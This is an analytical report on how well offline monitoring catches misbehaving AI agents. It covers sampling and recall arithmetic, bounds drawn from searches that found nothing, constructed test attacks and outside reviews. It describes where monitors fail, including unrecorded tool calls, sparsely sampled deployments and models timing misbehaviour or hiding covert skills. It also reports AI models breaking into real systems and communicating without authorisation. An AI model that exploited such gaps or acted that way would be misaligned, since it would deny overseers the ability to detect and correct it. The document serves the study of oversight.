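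A monitor can also pick calls at random and read each one together with everything before it. Anthropic's prompt-reading monitor works roughly this way, which probably explains how it could read about half the text from common scaffolds while sampling only a quarter of the significant calls. This method requires more reading than the sampling rate suggests, because in a run of 200 calls, a sampled call has on average about 100 calls before it. The monitor also doesn't read what the agent did after the sampled call, so it could read the harmless preparation for an attack and never see the attack.

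### Multiplying the steps

Reading is only one of the steps between an action and its discovery. For a single bad action:

detection probability = coverage × sampling rate × recall × share that review keeps

Each factor is the share of bad actions that get through one step towards being caught, out of those that got through the earlier steps. With a coverage of 98%, a sampling rate of 25%, a recall of 80% and a review process that keeps 90% of correct flags, the share caught is 0.98 × 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.176, or about 18%. The sampling rate comes from Anthropic's table. The other three values are illustrative, and none looks alarming on its own.

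| Improvement | Detection probability |
|---|---|
| None | 17.6% |
| Coverage rises from 98% to 100% | 18.0% |
| Review keeps every correct flag | 19.6% |
| Recall rises from 80% to 100% | 22.1% |
| The monitor reads everything | 70.6% |

The share of bad actions detected is a product of several shares, so it can't exceed the smallest of them, and the operator gains most by raising that one. With 0.2% sampling and the other values unchanged, the operator would detect about one bad action in 700. Perfect wrappers, monitors and reviewers would improve that only to one in 500.

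Reading everything also produces four times as many flags. If reviewers can handle no more flags than before and choose among them at random, the share of correct flags they keep falls from 90% to 22.5%, and the detection probability returns to 17.6%. More reading therefore helps only if the operator also hires more reviewers or improves the filter.

The calculation underestimates detection when a bad action can reach the monitor in more than one way. In April, Anthropic's prompt-reading monitor checked everything that the reply-only monitor had flagged, in addition to its own sample. If the reply-only monitor reads every reply and catches half the bad actions, the share of bad actions that reaches the prompt-reading monitor rises from 25% to 1 − 0.5 × 0.75 = 62.5%, and the detection probability rises to 44%. The increase is largest on common scaffolds, where the reply-only monitor reads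 all the replies with extended reasoning.

The chance of catching repeated bad actions is easy to overestimate. If each of ten bad actions had an independent 17.6% chance of being detected, the chance of detecting at least one would be 86%. But many detection failures are not independent. Calls to a tool without a wrapper go unrecorded every time, and a monitor that accepts an agent's account of events once will probably accept it again, as the replay of the Mythos 5 incident showed. If coverage, recall and review each succeed or fail for the agent as a whole, and only sampling varies from one action to the next, the chance of detecting at least one of the ten falls to 67%, and more actions cannot raise it above 71%.

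Review can also fail after someone notices the problem. In the September letter to Anthropic, Casar cites OpenAI's acknowledgement that one of its teams saw models communicating without authorisation as early as late May. The team's observation did not lead to an escalation.

### What an empty search proves

Suppose a monitor reads n runs and finds nothing wrong. If a share p of all runs is bad and the monitor has recall r, each run it reads has a probability of p × r of producing a correct flag. The chance of no flags at all is (1 − pr)^n, which is close to e^(−npr) when p is small. That chance falls to 5% when npr is about 3, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is:

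p ≤ 3 / (n × r)

With 300,000 runs read and a recall of 0.6, the upper bound on the rate of bad runs is 3/180,000, or one in 60,000. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one search in twenty would find no bad runs. An operator whose agents complete ten million runs a year could still have up to about 167 bad ones. Halving the bound requires doubling nr, the number of runs read times the recall. One confirmed case would raise the bound to about 4.7/(nr), or one in 38,000.

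The bound holds only under several assumptions, and some are doubtful in practice:

- The runs are a random sample of the activity in question. If all 300,000 came from common scaffolds, they say nothing about home-made scripts.
- The recall figure applies to real misbehaviour. If it is 0.1 instead of 0.6, the bound weakens to one in 10,000, and if the monitor cannot recognise some behaviour at all, there is no bound for it.
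- Review keeps every correct flag. If it keeps 90%, the bound becomes one in 54,000.
- Runs go wrong independently. If 100 runs share each set of instructions and all go wrong together, the operator has in effect examined 3,000 cases, and can conclude only that fewer than one set in 600 is bad.
- The rate stays the same. A new model or a new permission can change it overnight.

OpenAI's monitor placed no real conversation at its highest severity level. If it read 20 million runs with a recall of 0.6, the upper bound on the rate of scheming would be one in four million runs. If it caught only 1% of well-hidden scheming, the bound for that kind would be about one in 67,000. The public evidence does not favour either bound, because it includes no reliable measure of recall in real traffic.

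The arithmetic is different when staff search a whole collection and want to know how many cases remain. If M cases remain and the search has an independent chance r of finding each, it misses them all with probability (1 − r)^M. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and found no new case as severe as the four already known. If the search's recall, r, was 0.6, that result rules out four or more such cases remaining at 95% confidence. If recall was only 0.1, as many as 28 could remain. The number of transcripts searched does not enter into this calculation.

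A lack of flags also means little if hardly anyone was looking. thezvi paraphrases Anthropic as arguing, in part, that its monitoring would reveal models behaving very badly, and replies that Anthropic noticed its models breaking into real systems only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search. thezvi exaggerates the scale by saying all 141,006 reviewed runs had open internet access, when Anthropic had said only that Claude could have obtained it. The objection still seems right. Few runs of those tests had been read closely, so the earlier absence of findings was weak evidence.

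A model might also choose when to misbehave, which would make both the rate and the recall unstable. In its April risk update, Anthropic considers a misaligned model that must avoid being caught, and so either does nothing or acts only in ways that go unnoticed for many months. Anthropic accepts that, in this case, an absence of bad behaviour would not be enough evidence of alignment. It thought this case very unlikely for models up to Claude Opus 4.6, because it would expect to have seen less careful failures along the way. It gave this argument less weight for Claude Mythos Preview, because that model was a bigger advance than previous releases.

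The August report therefore depends heavily on a claim that the models lack strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight deliberately. Anthropic's evidence is that the models did poorly in tests of skills such as disguising their actions and reasoning without writing it down. thezvi agrees that the claim is probably true for now but points out that a model with these skills might recognise a test and hide them. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

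### Testing with constructed transcripts

All these calculations need a value for recall. Operators cannot get it from ordinary traffic because they do not know which bad runs the monitor missed, so they usually create some bad runs themselves. Staff write a transcript in which an agent does something harmful, or instruct a model to attempt a harmful side task, and then check whether the monitor flags the run. If they mix the transcript into ordinary traffic without telling the reviewers, they can also learn whether the filter passes it to a reviewer and whether the reviewer recognises it as harmful.

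Staff need about 140 transcripts to measure a recall near 90% to within five percentage points. The one published test of Anthropic's filter used only five planted transcripts. The filter kept four of them, which is compatible with a recall anywhere from 28% to more than 99%.

A realistic set of test attacks is harder to build than a large one. Suppose 30% of real attacks resemble the constructed ones, and the monitor catches 95% of those but only 20% of the others. Its recall on real attacks is then 42.5%, although it would score 95% on the test. People can write only the attacks they have thought of, and a model asked to write them may make the bad behaviour too obvious.

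Real incidents are a useful check on a monitor's test results. Anthropic's offline monitor caught at least 94% of constructed sabotage attempts but would probably have missed one of the three real incidents that Anthropic replayed. Three cases are too few to contradict the test result, because a monitor that catches 94% of attempts would still miss at least one of three about 17% of the time. The replay was more useful for showing why the monitor failed, which the constructed tests had not done.

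GovAI argues that outsiders cannot tell from what Anthropic and OpenAI have published how well either company's offline monitoring works overall. As far as its researchers knew, no other company had published anything on the subject. They object that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag constructed attacks but not how many of those attacks the later filters pass on to a person. They also argue that OpenAI's comparison with employees' own reports means little if employees catch only obvious cases.

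GovAI makes five recommendations. The table sets them beside the figures that the companies have made public.

| Recommendation | Published so far |
|---|---|
| Report the share of model outputs monitored, for each type of deployment | Anthropic: the sampling rates above, but none for its August extension. OpenAI: less than 0.1% of internal coding-agent traffic unmonitored |
| Report the share of constructed attacks that the pipeline sends to human review | Anthropic: 94% to 97% flagged by the monitor; four of five kept by the filter in a separate test. OpenAI: a perfect monitor score in one sabotage test |
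| Report the share of those attacks that reviewers escalate | Apparently nothing from either company |
| Report the time between an attack and its detection | OpenAI: automated review within 30 minutes of the end of an interaction. Anthropic: dates for some individual incidents |
| Make constructed attacks similar to the real attacks a model might attempt | OpenAI: an acknowledgement that its test was easier than real use in several respects |

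Separate figures for each type of deployment matter because an average can hide the least-monitored type. Suppose an operator samples 25% of the traffic in deployments that make up 90% of its total, and 0.2% of the rest. The average sampling rate is 22.5%, but if half the bad actions occur in the less-sampled 10% of traffic, a monitor will read only 12.6% of all bad actions.

The published numbers allow a rough estimate for Anthropic. If the monitor flags 94% of the sabotage attempts it reads and the filter keeps 80% of those, about 75% would reach a person. With 25% sampling, about 19% of all attempts would. Unrecorded calls, reviewers' mistakes and attacks that are harder to spot than the constructed ones could lower that figure, and anything the reply-only monitor would have passed on could raise it. The estimate also combines tests from different months and relies on only five transcripts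 for one step, so GovAI's complaint still applies.

Neither company appears to have replied publicly to GovAI. Companies have a reason to keep some details private. The blogger reports that Anthropic left descriptions of specific weaknesses out of its public report to keep them out of search indexes and future models' training data. But GovAI is asking mainly for percentages and times, which would reveal much less than a description of how the monitoring fails.

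### What outside reviewers could check

In separate three-week exercises that METR published in March and October 2026, outside testers found new weaknesses in Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitoring. Recall may therefore be lower against an agent that looks for gaps than on constructed transcripts.

Reviewers of a company's written argument address a different question, and the value of their review depends on what they can see. In March, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but found several of the supporting claims weak. METR had access to Anthropic's report, a non-public version of it, outside research, its own measurements of the model and preliminary results from unreleased tests.

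Jurkovic and colleagues based their October review of the misalignment section in Anthropic's August report solely on the company's internal report, and described their work as "relatively lightweight". They could assess whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from its sampling rates and test results, but could not independently confirm those numbers. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. It redacted nothing, and METR made small changes after the company's comments but kept its conclusions the same. Anthropic had engaged the reviewers before it announced broader access for independent evaluators, and METR expects different terms for future work.
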